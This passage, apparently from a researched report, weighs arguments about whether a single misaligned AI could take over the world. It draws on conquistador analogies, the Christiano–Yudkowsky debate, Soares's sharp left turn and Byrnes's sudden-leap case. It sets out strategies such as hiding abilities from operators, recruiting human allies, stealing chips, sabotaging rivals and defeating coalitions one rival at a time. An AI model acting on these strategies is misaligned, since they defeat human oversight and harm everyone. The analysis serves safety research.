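| Afonso de Albuquerque | Ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannons than he had |

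Cortés and Pizarro each talked their way close to an emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo thought their weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guessed that they would have lacked the necessary skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. He concluded that an AI might need only a moderate advantage of the same kind, perhaps with better software for drones, hacking and propaganda but no new physical technology.

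Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, causing the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that Cortés had already seized the emperor and found allies before smallpox struck the Aztecs. Even if disease had killed 90% of the defenders, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. Barnett thought this underestimated the damage, because a society that loses 90% of its people may also lose its chain of command.

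Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion with the words "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He then wrote down what he expected the histories to show, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, including that guns had not mattered much and that disease had helped Pizarro mostly by thinning the native armies and starting a civil war. After reading three long books, he withdrew the qualification. A critic could still reply that only Afonso's case is free of such disruption, and that Afonso was trying to take ports, not whole empires.

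The local allies matter more to the lesson. When Cortés launched his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000. The army that took the city was therefore large, and most of it was fighting an old enemy. Kokotajlo included this in his explanation in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he described takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. One reader of the talk added that the Spanish left local rulers and systems of tribute in place, simply replaced the Aztecs as the imperial power in some areas, and took much longer to establish direct control.

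Another objection is that the technological gap was larger than Kokotajlo thought. A commenter quoted a military historian who considered Native American armies "thousands of years behind" Old World armies and thought that any one of horses, steel or disciplined formations would probably have been enough to win. The same historian described Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor and saw no strong conflict with his own account. A listener at his talk suggested that armor had made the Spanish almost impossible to hurt. Kokotajlo answered that many of them had exchanged it for Aztec cloth armor, and that they were nearly wiped out several times.

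These cases are good evidence that a group with very few resources can sometimes win by using other people's armies. They are much weaker evidence that it can do so with only a small technological lead, because historians disagree about how small the lead was. An AI that relied on human allies would also have to compete for them with governments that had their own AIs and probably knew how Cortés had won. None of this depends on a generality threshold or a self-improvement loop, though. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI could begin a takeover while it was still far from outmatching the world. In 2021 he contrasted his view with that of Carlsmith, who gave a misaligned AI only a 40% chance of taking over even if it had escaped, sought power and done at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

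### Would the economy change first?

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over whether weaker AIs would transform the economy before any AI could end the world. Christiano thought they would, while Yudkowsky expected economic growth to continue at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo had already objected to measuring a takeoff by economic growth, since an AI might take over before growth accelerated.

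Yudkowsky's first reason was regulation. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely affect the economy. Similarly, a company might be able to build a true self-driving car, but its AI would end the world a few years before regulators approved the car. On this view, AI can't change the economy very much until it is clever enough to get around governments, and by then it is already dangerous.

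He also thought small improvements could cause large changes in behavior. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, to avoid being caught, while one that could hide everything would act. The second AI might be only slightly better than the first and arrive a few hours later. This threshold exists because being caught once is enough to ruin the plan, and it has nothing to do with how general the AI is.

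Christiano replied that large jumps mostly happen in neglected areas. He argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, one of Yudkowsky's examples, improved suddenly because a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer could previously write one of the best systems. He expected that by the time AI became dangerous, companies would have invested trillions of dollars in it and found most of the easy gains. If one system could become overwhelmingly powerful in a day, he argued, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have become powerful first. He also thought it unlikely that every country would forbid AI from improving factories, robots, solar panels and chips.

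Yudkowsky thought the investment might not go to the right approach. The Wright brothers' airplane and the first nuclear reactor were odd prototypes, and the world was spending far more on other kinds of transport and weapons. A company might similarly put a billion dollars into an unpopular approach to AI before anyone else had spent a tenth as much on it.

He also answered Christiano's point about universality. He agreed that the first general AI might have a simpler mind than a chimpanzee's, but thought it could have abilities that no early human had. When our ancestors began to think in a general way, they could not write computer programs, do exact arithmetic, or become superhuman at Go after a day of practice. Engineers could then give the new system 100 times as much computing power. This is the best reply to Christiano in the exchange because it shows how an AI could be weak in one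 sense when it crossed the threshold and still be formidable. It does not show that rivals would lack similar systems.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky said that if AI became widespread enough to make the world economy grow by 10% in a year, that would look much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. Christiano forecast that poor coding assistants would lead to slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before the end. The first part has happened. The best assistant in 2021 was of doubtful use, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. But Yudkowsky had named programming as one of the few lightly regulated fields in which AI might advance quickly, so this does not show which of them was right.

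Economic growth is an indirect measure of whether one AI could take over. Regulation might keep AI out of hospitals and building sites without keeping it out of rival laboratories and armies. Yudkowsky could then be right that the economy would hardly change, even if Christiano is also right that the most powerful AI would have close competitors.

Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano reached what both saw as their real disagreement. Yudkowsky thought the AI that ended the world might be the first to get better simply by using more computing power, the first to acquire "the real core of generality", the first whose improvements fed on one another like a nuclear chain reaction, or more than one of these. Self-improvement was now only one of several possible triggers. Christiano said he believed none of these models and called them "bonkers".

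## The 2022 claim that general intelligence alone is enough

In June 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares each published an argument that an AI could take over without self-improvement. Soares's post is mostly about alignment, because he wanted to persuade researchers that they were neglecting the hardest part of that problem. Only a few paragraphs explain how a single AI would come to threaten the world, but they are the clearest short statement of the claim that general intelligence is enough for takeover.

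### Soares's argument

Soares presents the argument as his guess about how AI progress will go. It has five steps:

1. One team builds an AI whose abilities carry over very well to situations far outside its training.
2. The AI masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
3. It probably needs no explicit training for its most skilled feats.
4. Its mastery is great enough that it "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world".
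5. Its good behavior does not carry over along with its abilities, so its makers can no longer direct it.

He expects abilities to carry over because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold whatever someone is counting. An AI that has learned enough of these lessons can work out how to do things nobody trained it to do.

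Soares sees no similar set of lessons about which goals to pursue. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire helped them do so. When humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they did not start trying to have as many descendants as possible, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. He thinks an AI would likewise become better at thinking without coming to share its makers' goals.

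Soares does not argue separately for the step from mastering several sciences to threatening the world, which is the step where the takeover happens. He writes that the AI will master these fields to a high enough degree to threaten everyone, so he defines the degree of mastery by its result. An AI that became the world's best biologist but lost to the security teams hunting it would not have the mastery he means. Whether any AI will reach that degree before other people have AIs that can stop it remains open.

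Soares expected some readers to think he meant an intelligence explosion, so he writes in a footnote, "I'm not talking about recursive self-improvement". He means something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". He argues that humans easily outstrip other animals even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to improve them repeatedly. This comparison is good evidence that one kind of mind can dominate others without redesigning itself. It is weaker evidence that general intelligence alone is enough, because humans may have had other advantages over those animals.

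In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger describe how their side came to put less weight on self-improvement. Around 2008, they recall, most people they argued with thought that AI was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that growth would continue as usual. Their side answered that a sufficiently smart AI could improve itself recursively and would eventually leave humans far behind. The big change over the following decade was realizing that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that could do extraordinary things before it did much self-improvement. Deep learning had produced capable systems that nobody understood. If the first general AI has a complicated and messy enough mind, it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself.

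One reader objected that this account makes the loop sound like a debating point, when the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had intended to build a self-improving AI. The reader has a point, and Soares and Bensinger say such an AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning. They still give self-improvement a decent chance of playing an important early role.

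### The state with a slightly weaker AI

Soares anticipates the obvious objection that, before a small team could build an AI able to kill everyone with biotechnology, some larger body such as a state would have an AI that was somewhat worse at biotechnology but good enough to keep any single system from taking control of the future. Christiano made much the same argument in 2018.

Soares answers that natural selection is the only real example of a process producing intelligence. Selection acted continuously, yet the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity bend sharply where humans appear, because humans with machines far outperform other animals. If a continuous process led to such an abrupt jump once, steady work on AI might do so again, and the state's slightly earlier system might come just before the jump.

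Soares reports three common responses. Some people say that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer, and others say that humans were not so far above the trend. A third group says that humans won by inventing culture, and that nothing that arises inside human culture could beat humanity the same way. Soares does not answer these objections. "Rather than arguing further here", he writes that failing to believe in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That is understandable in a post about alignment research, but it leaves his claim about takeover dependent on a single comparison.

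He also admits that his view is hard to test. He thinks most of the advance warning we will get has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the thresholds, but hopes he would recognize them.

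### Yudkowsky's second point

Yudkowsky made his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. His second point is that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" could easily gain overwhelming power of its own through any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". A channel is any way for the AI to affect the outside world, and an ordinary internet connection would be enough. He reuses his 2008 example of mail-order proteins. The AI emails DNA sequences to a supplier, and somebody it has bribed or persuaded mixes the proteins in a beaker to form a tiny factory, which builds machines that can kill everyone at once.

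This time he assumes that the AI has the necessary knowledge, instead of using recursive self-improvement to explain how it got it. His argument therefore covers only what would happen once an AI was clever enough.

He does give some reasons to think AI could become that clever. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day. Critics of his nanotechnology example used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out protein folding. He notes that they ask this less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Both programs are good examples of AI exceeding what people thought possible in one field, but neither had to deal with anyone trying to stop it.

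Later in 2022, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* recorded what eight members of the team thought of each item on the list. The second point was among those they agreed with most. One of them added that the words "sufficiently high" were "doing a lot of the work". Another thought that a careless developer could lose control to an AI that only gave written advice to many people who tended to follow it, but probably did not accept Yudkowsky's account of how the takeover would happen. We can infer little from their agreement about the imagined AI that masters several sciences, because almost anyone can accept that some level of ability would be enough and still doubt that the first general AI will have it.

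AI Impacts objects that an AI that killed everyone on Earth, as in Yudkowsky's example, would not necessarily have won, because it would probably doom itself too. Yudkowsky's claim that the AI's new power would not depend on human infrastructure is his answer to this problem. If that claim is wrong, the AI would have to keep people alive and working for some time, and they could use that time to resist.

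Yudkowsky gives five examples of an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. One has permission to build nanotechnology. Another can get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients for it, and a third understands people well enough to manipulate them like machinery. Only the other two involve AI improving AI. One builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers, and one improves itself until it can do what the others do. An AI could still become dangerous through self-improvement, but it might already be dangerous when its training ends.

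In his fourth point, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well. Elsewhere in the list he imagines a competitor catching up in six months. His argument does not depend on a long lead, because he thinks a sufficiently powerful AI would need far less time to gain control than rivals would need to catch up.

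He also concludes from this that a safe AI would have to do something drastic, which he calls a "pivotal act", to stop other projects from soon building dangerous ones. His example is destroying all the world's advanced computer chips. He argues that no weak AI could do anything of the kind, since people with the same level of ability cannot do it now. If he is right, the state in Soares's objection could not use its weaker AI to make the world safe before the stronger one arrived.

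Yudkowsky's main evidence is that people have looked for a weak system that could do this and not found one. The DeepMind researchers disagreed with each other about the claim. Some agreed that a single drastic action would require great power, but others thought narrower AI might help people cooperate to reduce the danger, or that Western laboratories might at least agree among themselves to slow down. A state would also not need to prevent every dangerous AI forever to defeat a particular one.

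Yudkowsky expected that if several superintelligences existed, they would cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. That would still be a takeover, but by several systems rather than one.

### DeepMind's version of the sharp left turn

In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried to make Soares's argument more concrete by dividing it into three claims: an AI's abilities generalize to many fields its training did not cover; methods that kept earlier systems aligned stop working during this change; and people cannot prevent the change or keep the AI aligned through it.

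They treated two further claims as optional: that abilities in different fields all generalize at the same time, and that this happens abruptly. Either would increase the danger, but the threat requires neither. An AI could gain abilities in one field after another over several years and still end up beyond its makers' control if they failed to keep up.

They also suggested how an abrupt change might happen without any redesign. An AI may be improving steadily at many skills but lack one that it needs to use them well. For instance, it might be good at programming, chemistry and persuasion but not know that it is an AI, or how its developers train and use it. When it learns this, it can suddenly make plans that use everything else it knows. Or the AI might begin to learn outside training, perhaps by writing notes to itself, much as humans pass on knowledge through culture faster than evolution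 could change their genes.

The third claim comes closest to describing a takeover. Vika and colleagues give two ways in which people might fail to intervene. They might not notice the change, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention. Or they might notice but be unable to make enough progress on alignment in time. In both cases people fail to fix the AI, but they might still defeat it by cutting its power, tracing its copies or using other AIs against it. The three claims together would give the world a very capable AI that nobody can realign, but not necessarily one with a lead over other AIs.

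In Google DeepMind's later plan for the safety of advanced AI, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead assume that capability will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. They allow that progress might accelerate in calendar time, because AI could increase the research effort. Under their assumption, a project would not leap far ahead of a competitor that used nearly as much computing power and research effort, unless it had a better way of using them.

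### What the rise of humans can show

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a fairly small biological change can have enormous consequences, but much weaker evidence about what would happen between an AI and the people who built it.

AI companies build their systems and can test them, keep them locked up and switch off any that behave suspiciously. Chimpanzees did not build early humans and had no such control over them. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem can adjust an AI's training and so have a better chance than natural selection did, but he doubts that the current proposals for doing so are good enough.

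Chimpanzees also never had an ally slightly less capable than humans, whereas the state in his imagined objection has an AI slightly less capable than the leading one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether such an ally would have made a difference.

General intelligence can also exist for a long time before it produces advances like flight. Yudkowsky describes a "50,000 year Cro-Magnon takeoff", with farming appearing about 40,000 years after it began. He is comparing this with natural selection, which is much slower. But on Soares's own measures, airspeed and altitude, geese outperformed every human for nearly all of those 50,000 years, because nobody flew until the balloon flights of 1783.

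Humans could take tens of thousands of years to turn their intelligence into control because chimpanzees were not catching up. An AI whose rivals were six months behind would need to do the same within six months, or find a way to hold those rivals back.

A modern AI would not have to repeat all of human history, because it starts with textbooks, computers and a global economy. In a follow-up post, Soares argues that most of its gains might come after training, in the same way that much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. He expects a general system to "snowball", with each thing it learns helping it to learn more, and to end the world before people assisted by narrower AIs can save it. So even without recursive self-improvement, the argument still depends on a feedback loop, though this one improves the AI's knowledge rather than the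 design of its mind.

Human culture may also be a reason to doubt that AI will make a new leap. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose argument Steven Byrnes reviews in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Language models already take in huge amounts of human knowledge. If passing on knowledge was the big change, AI has already made it, and there is no reason to expect another jump of the same kind.

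Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this leaves out most of what makes knowledge grow. People also have to judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones for generations. He compares this to locking a group of mathematicians in a building with pens and paper. After a month they will know more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. An AI that could do this in every field might get as far beyond today's human knowledge as today's is beyond ancient Egypt's.

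Byrnes shows that a further jump is possible even if Pope is right about the transmission of ideas. But his example of mathematicians also shows how collective the process is. Most human knowledge came from many people checking and extending one another's work, and a single AI system would have to do that alone or with copies of itself.

### The premises that takeover still needs

Even if Soares's guess is right, one AI would gain control only if its jump in ability were very large, its rivals failed to make the same jump in time, and it could turn that ability into control fast enough.

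*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the fullest case for a large jump. It restates the argument with a focus on AI that can do the full range of human science. Human brains did not evolve for science and are bad at some of the thinking it requires. Most people can barely multiply two small multi-digit numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in working memory at once. Engineers can deliberately design AI for scientific ability, and they can run it on more hardware. Training a capable AI also takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run many copies.

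Any one of these advantages might take AI well past human scientists, so AI would stop near the human level only if all of them failed. That is a persuasive reason to doubt that AI will pause for long at human ability, but it concerns only the gap between AI and people. A rival's AI would also be software, with the same large memory and ability to use more hardware. The essay's short summary nevertheless goes straight from vastly exceeding human scientific ability to "conferring a decisive advantage", without explaining why only one project would have such a system.

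Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between AI and human defenses as AI's capability minus society's ability to control it. This gap grows if capability grows faster than control, but they caution that it may still be small and may never reach the point where control fails. Its size depends on how much faster capability grows and for how long.

Yudkowsky estimates that rivals would be six months to two years behind, a fairly modest lead, and Christiano replied that such an AI would face others nearly as capable. Whether it could take over then depends on how fast it can act. Yudkowsky proposes that it would use nanotechnology, which in his example requires little more than an email and a beaker. A slower route would give rivals time to catch up, even if he is right about everything else.

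### Byrnes's case for a sudden leap

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes tried to supply much of what was missing. He believes that a small group could suddenly produce a superintelligence in a world much like today's, without recursive self-improvement. Unlike most people who work on AI safety, he does not think that large language models will reach superintelligence. He expects it to come from a more brain-like kind of AI that nobody has invented yet.

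Byrnes argues from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers will one day find. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about a hundred million units with much the same structure, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit into the small human genome, which changed only a little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain learned to farm, program computers and build rockets.

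He thinks an AI of this kind could reach human level, training included, on about one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022. Turning a system that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper estimate for how long the change would take. In the forecast *AI 2027*, AI researchers do millions of person-years of work to make the same advance.

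Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to explain how this differs from an intelligence explosion:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In the usual story of a fast takeoff, improvement gets harder, but AIs do the research, so the effort grows even faster. In Byrnes's story, the effort hardly changes, but improvement becomes easy once somebody finds the right algorithm, so progress is fast even if people do all the research.

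Byrnes accepts that self-improvement could also happen, but thinks it would only shorten an already short period. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be just as good at everything else, because both depend on the same general competence. No one else in the dispute has separated the generality threshold from the self-improvement loop as clearly. Later in the essay, Byrnes does describe a kind of loop when he explains how the first such AI would stay ahead. If it steals some chips, it can use them to steal more, or to improve itself and sabotage competitors.

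That passage is part of Byrnes's argument that a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to avoid. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly protected computers, profitable trades and people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano had suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities before a dangerous AI arrived. Byrnes replies that the number of opportunities depends on how capable the AI is. Even if a mediocre AI had none left to exploit, a superintelligence might still find enough to crush all its competitors. He thinks this would remain true if AI advanced in three or five steps, because at least one step would be large enough to give an AI a decisive advantage.

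Whether a new AI could overpower the older ones depends on how many steps the climb takes. Suppose, as a simplification, that the whole climb multiplies an AI's power by a million. With five equal steps, each new AI is about sixteen times as powerful as the one before. With twenty, it is about twice as powerful, and a few older systems together could match it. Byrnes thinks progress that gradual is implausible, so his case for a decisive advantage depends on his case for a sudden leap.

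Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed the leap in a reply under the essay. He expects somebody to build a weaker version of the new kind of AI first and make up for its faults with a huge amount of computing power. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

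He also did not think that a simple core would make progress quick. Thirty pages could explain much of how modern language models work, yet it took years of research to make them this good. Even in Go, where the final improvement looked sudden, programs took many years to go from the level of a weak human player to that of the best. From published results for a version of AlphaZero's predecessor, Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes between 30 and 300 times as much computing power. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly around the level of top human experts, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, an improvement of the same size, five and a half standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

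Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. He argued that slow progress would require an obstacle that lets the AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of research, and he could not see what that obstacle would be. Greenblatt answered that the obstacle was inefficiency. The first systems might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and finding better algorithms or building enough chips would take time.

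Byrnes also expected language models to help researchers find the new kind of AI only in the way other useful software does. If language models instead found the algorithm he thought was missing almost by themselves, the leap would result from AI improving AI after all. He wrote that he was not sure he would care, because he was concerned with the world after the discovery.

If training a superintelligence takes as little computing power as he estimates, it would also be harder for one AI to stay ahead. Once people know the method, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train one. He mentions this to show why governments could not regulate the technology, but the first AI would also have to compete with those groups. He thinks training a new system to adult human level would take perhaps a couple of weeks. If the method leaked on the day the first AI was ready,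 that AI might have only those weeks, plus the time its rivals needed to pass human level, to stop them.

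## The reply that a leap in generality yields one power among several

If rivals could train a similar system within weeks, the first AI to make a leap would soon be one of several with similar abilities. Critics of the 2022 claim think people would already be using other AIs that were nearly as capable when it made the leap. Christiano gave this answer to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published in June 2022, the same month as *AGI Ruin*.

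### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought that powerful AIs had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, and that people would have very little chance of staying in control if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were already running on a server farm somewhere. But he rejected Yudkowsky's account of how AI would reach that point. He thought an AI would easily build nanotechnology and overwhelm everyone if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful system, but he expected weaker AIs to come first. By the time any AI could defeat humanity decisively with nanotechnology, he argued, others would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

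If weaker AIs have already killed everyone, perhaps with ordinary weapons that people let them control, the takeover has happened without any leap. If they have advanced research instead, people will be better prepared for the AI that eventually masters nanotechnology, because they will have had help from AIs almost as good. They may have more secure computers, faster ways to make vaccines and some nanotechnology of their own.

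Yudkowsky often imagines AIs that hide their abilities until they can win, so people would get little use out of the weaker ones. Christiano answered that companies constantly train AIs to do things that look impressive, so training would weed out any AI that held back. For example, an AI that could design half of a nanomachine but pretended it couldn't would score worse than one that handed over the design. So before any AI can build nanotechnology, some AI will have openly done something slightly less impressive. This seems right for abilities that companies want and can measure. The argument applies less well to intentions, since an AI could show its full skill at chemistry and still hide what it meant to do with it.

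Christiano also expected governments to fight back. Objecting to Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", he argued that a company powerful enough to destroy the world's advanced chips could also dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. Christiano was writing about a company with an obedient AI. A misaligned AI would face the same governments and would also have to deceive or defeat its own developer, although fewer people might be watching for it.

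Elsewhere in the list, he has much less faith in governments. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the world might respond to AI risk in a totally unproductive way, and says COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to a new challenge. The two views are consistent if governments respond better to a visible grab for power than to a warning about one. But then his reply depends on somebody noticing the attempt in time.

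He also thought there was a good chance of an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower humans and leave them little opportunity to resist, and he complained that people kept replacing this with milder scenarios. He guessed that in less than a year the world could go from using AI only for research to having AI-controlled killer robots everywhere. He and Yudkowsky therefore both think a takeover could be sudden, but they disagree about whether a single AI could carry one out in a world that earlier AIs had hardly changed.

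Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. This one rests largely on his 2018 case for gradual progress, which will not persuade a reader who agrees with Soares that the state's slightly weaker AI might come just before the jump.

### How far intelligence alone would take an AI

Even without rivals, an AI smarter than every individual person would still have to overpower humanity as a whole. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (August 2022), Katja Grace gave several reasons to doubt that an AI somewhat more capable than the best human could do this.

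Grace argued that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because of what millions of other people have discovered, built and traded. Someone twice as smart as everybody else today can buy a larger share of the technology everyone uses, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good. The project to build the first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concluded that a somewhat superhuman AI might greatly speed up a few projects, but would not outdo a whole society at science and weapons.

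This is a serious problem for the takeover argument if the AI is only a little better than the best scientist in each field. It is less of a problem if the AI is far better, or if its developer runs so many copies that they amount to a society. Grace guessed that AIs would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. She noted an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If no mathematician can solve a problem, all of them together can't solve it either, so an AI slightly better than the best one would surpass everybody. If a takeover depended mainly on one such insight, the size of human society would offer little protection.

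An AI would also have trouble turning its work into power. Most people get their share of society's wealth by selling their labor, but an AI's wages would normally go to its owner. It might have no right to own property, sign contracts or vote. A brilliant AI could make its developer rich without gaining any wealth itself, unless it stole the money or found people willing to act for it.

Humans will have better tools too. In 2015, an AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than any human artist. By late 2022, such an AI would hardly have been faster than an artist using the latest AI software. Grace therefore thought an independent AI should be compared with people who use AI as a tool. She expected the independent AI to keep an advantage mainly in brief, fast tasks, just as skill at mental arithmetic helps with grocery shopping but not with buying a house, when anyone has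 time to use a calculator. This is less reassuring if the takeover consists of brief, fast tasks, as a cyberattack might.

If people can't tell what goals an AI has, they may prefer a slightly less capable system that they understand better. That could keep a misaligned AI out of important jobs, but only if its advantage is small enough for employers to give up.

Some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. No AI can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and even a very intelligent one may not be able to forecast the weather much further ahead than we can. Grace thought there was more room in contests, where the result depends on being better than the opponent. But if both sides get better AI, their gains may cancel out. She imagined incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defense lawyers, with everything staying as it was. A takeover is also a contest, so this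 casts doubt on a takeover only if the defenders have comparable AI.

Grace also questioned whether intelligence usually beats other advantages, noting that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. She cited estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, a useful advantage but far short of domination. Money, allies and a good reputation also help people gain power, and a new AI might have none of them. People may be too alike for these comparisons to tell us much, though Grace argued that human ability varies a great deal, citing the large gap between ordinary chess players and the best. Still, an AI might exceed all humans by more than they differ from one another.

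Whether the AIs could take over also depends a lot on how much thinking they do and what they think about. They probably can't if all of them together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they are as capable as a million present-day civilizations. Between these extremes, an AI that spends nearly all its time on assigned work may have too little time left to plan a takeover.

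Grace doubted that AI would pass quickly through this middle range. A feedback loop can be slow. For example, technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries. Like Pope, she thought humans might have pulled ahead of chimpanzees through better communication, which AIs already have. She also doubted that many goals would make taking over the world worth the effort, but this report is about an AI that would take over if it could.

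She ended by applying the whole argument to corporations. A large corporation can do far more than any one person, and its goals don't exactly match humanity's. The same reasoning would seem to show that corporations will destroy us, yet people mostly keep them under control. The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who coordinate poorly and can refuse to go along. That is a good answer, but it means that superhuman ability alone is not enough to explain the danger. The explanation has to be something AIs have and corporations lack, such as unlimited copies or perfect loyalty among their parts.

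Grace's reasons apply best to AI that is only slightly beyond human ability, and companies are unlikely to stop there. If they keep making better systems, one may eventually be able to defeat the world of 2022, but by then the world will have better defenses, more experience with misbehaving AIs and other strong AIs to help. Grace still thought an AI catastrophe was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could conclude that one was overwhelmingly likely.

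### Why the strongest AI could still lose

A short lead would limit what one AI could do to win alone. If training a successor takes three to six months, a project with a three-month lead will be at most one generation ahead, even with a self-improvement loop. Winning elections or buying most of the world's computers would probably take years, so an AI with a short lead might instead try to sabotage the computers its rivals were using for training.

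An AI that missed its first chance to take over might still do so slowly. Larger powers can often grow faster because they have more resources to invest, and in strategy games a small early advantage can become an unbeatable empire. But when the other players are human, they usually see who is winning, stop fighting each other and attack the leader together.

Suppose there are six equally strong AIs, each with a strength of 1, and one of them makes a leap that triples its strength. For simplicity, suppose that allies can add up their strengths and that the stronger side always wins. The leader can easily beat any one rival, and it can beat any two together. Three can hold it to a draw, and four can defeat it. If all five combine, they outmatch it by 5 to 3. A larger leap changes the result:

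| Leader's strength after the leap | Rivals needed to defeat it | Leader against all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | Loses, 1.5 to 5 |
| 3 | 4 | Loses, 3 to 5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | Loses, 4.5 to 5 |
| 6 | More than 5 | Wins, 6 to 5 |

The coalition fails once the leader is more than five times as strong as each rival. If power doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.2 times as strong, so a jump that multiplied its strength by a little over four would be enough. A sixteenfold step, as in Byrnes's five-step climb, would far exceed that.

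Even a leader with a strength of 6 may not stay ahead for long. If one rival makes the same leap, the coalition's strength rises from 5 to 10 while the leader's stays at 6. If the leader has no self-improvement loop and hasn't won by then, a fairly stable group of powerful AIs is much more likely than a single ruler. This is the strongest argument for expecting a misaligned AI to be one power among several.

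The example favors the coalition, though. If distrust and secrecy waste two-fifths of the five rivals' effort, their combined strength is only 3, and a leader of strength 3 can hold them to a draw. Each rival may also prefer to let the others do the fighting, and if two stay out, the leader again faces a strength of 3. The leader might also persuade one rival to join it by promising a share of the winnings, as Cortés did with the Aztecs' enemies, which would make the sides 4 to 4.

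The leader could also attack its rivals one at a time before they organize. If it captures the first rival's computers without losing anything, its strength rises to 4, equal to that of the remaining rivals combined. A second such victory puts it ahead by 5 to 3. The coalition therefore has to form early, when the leader may still look like just another successful product.

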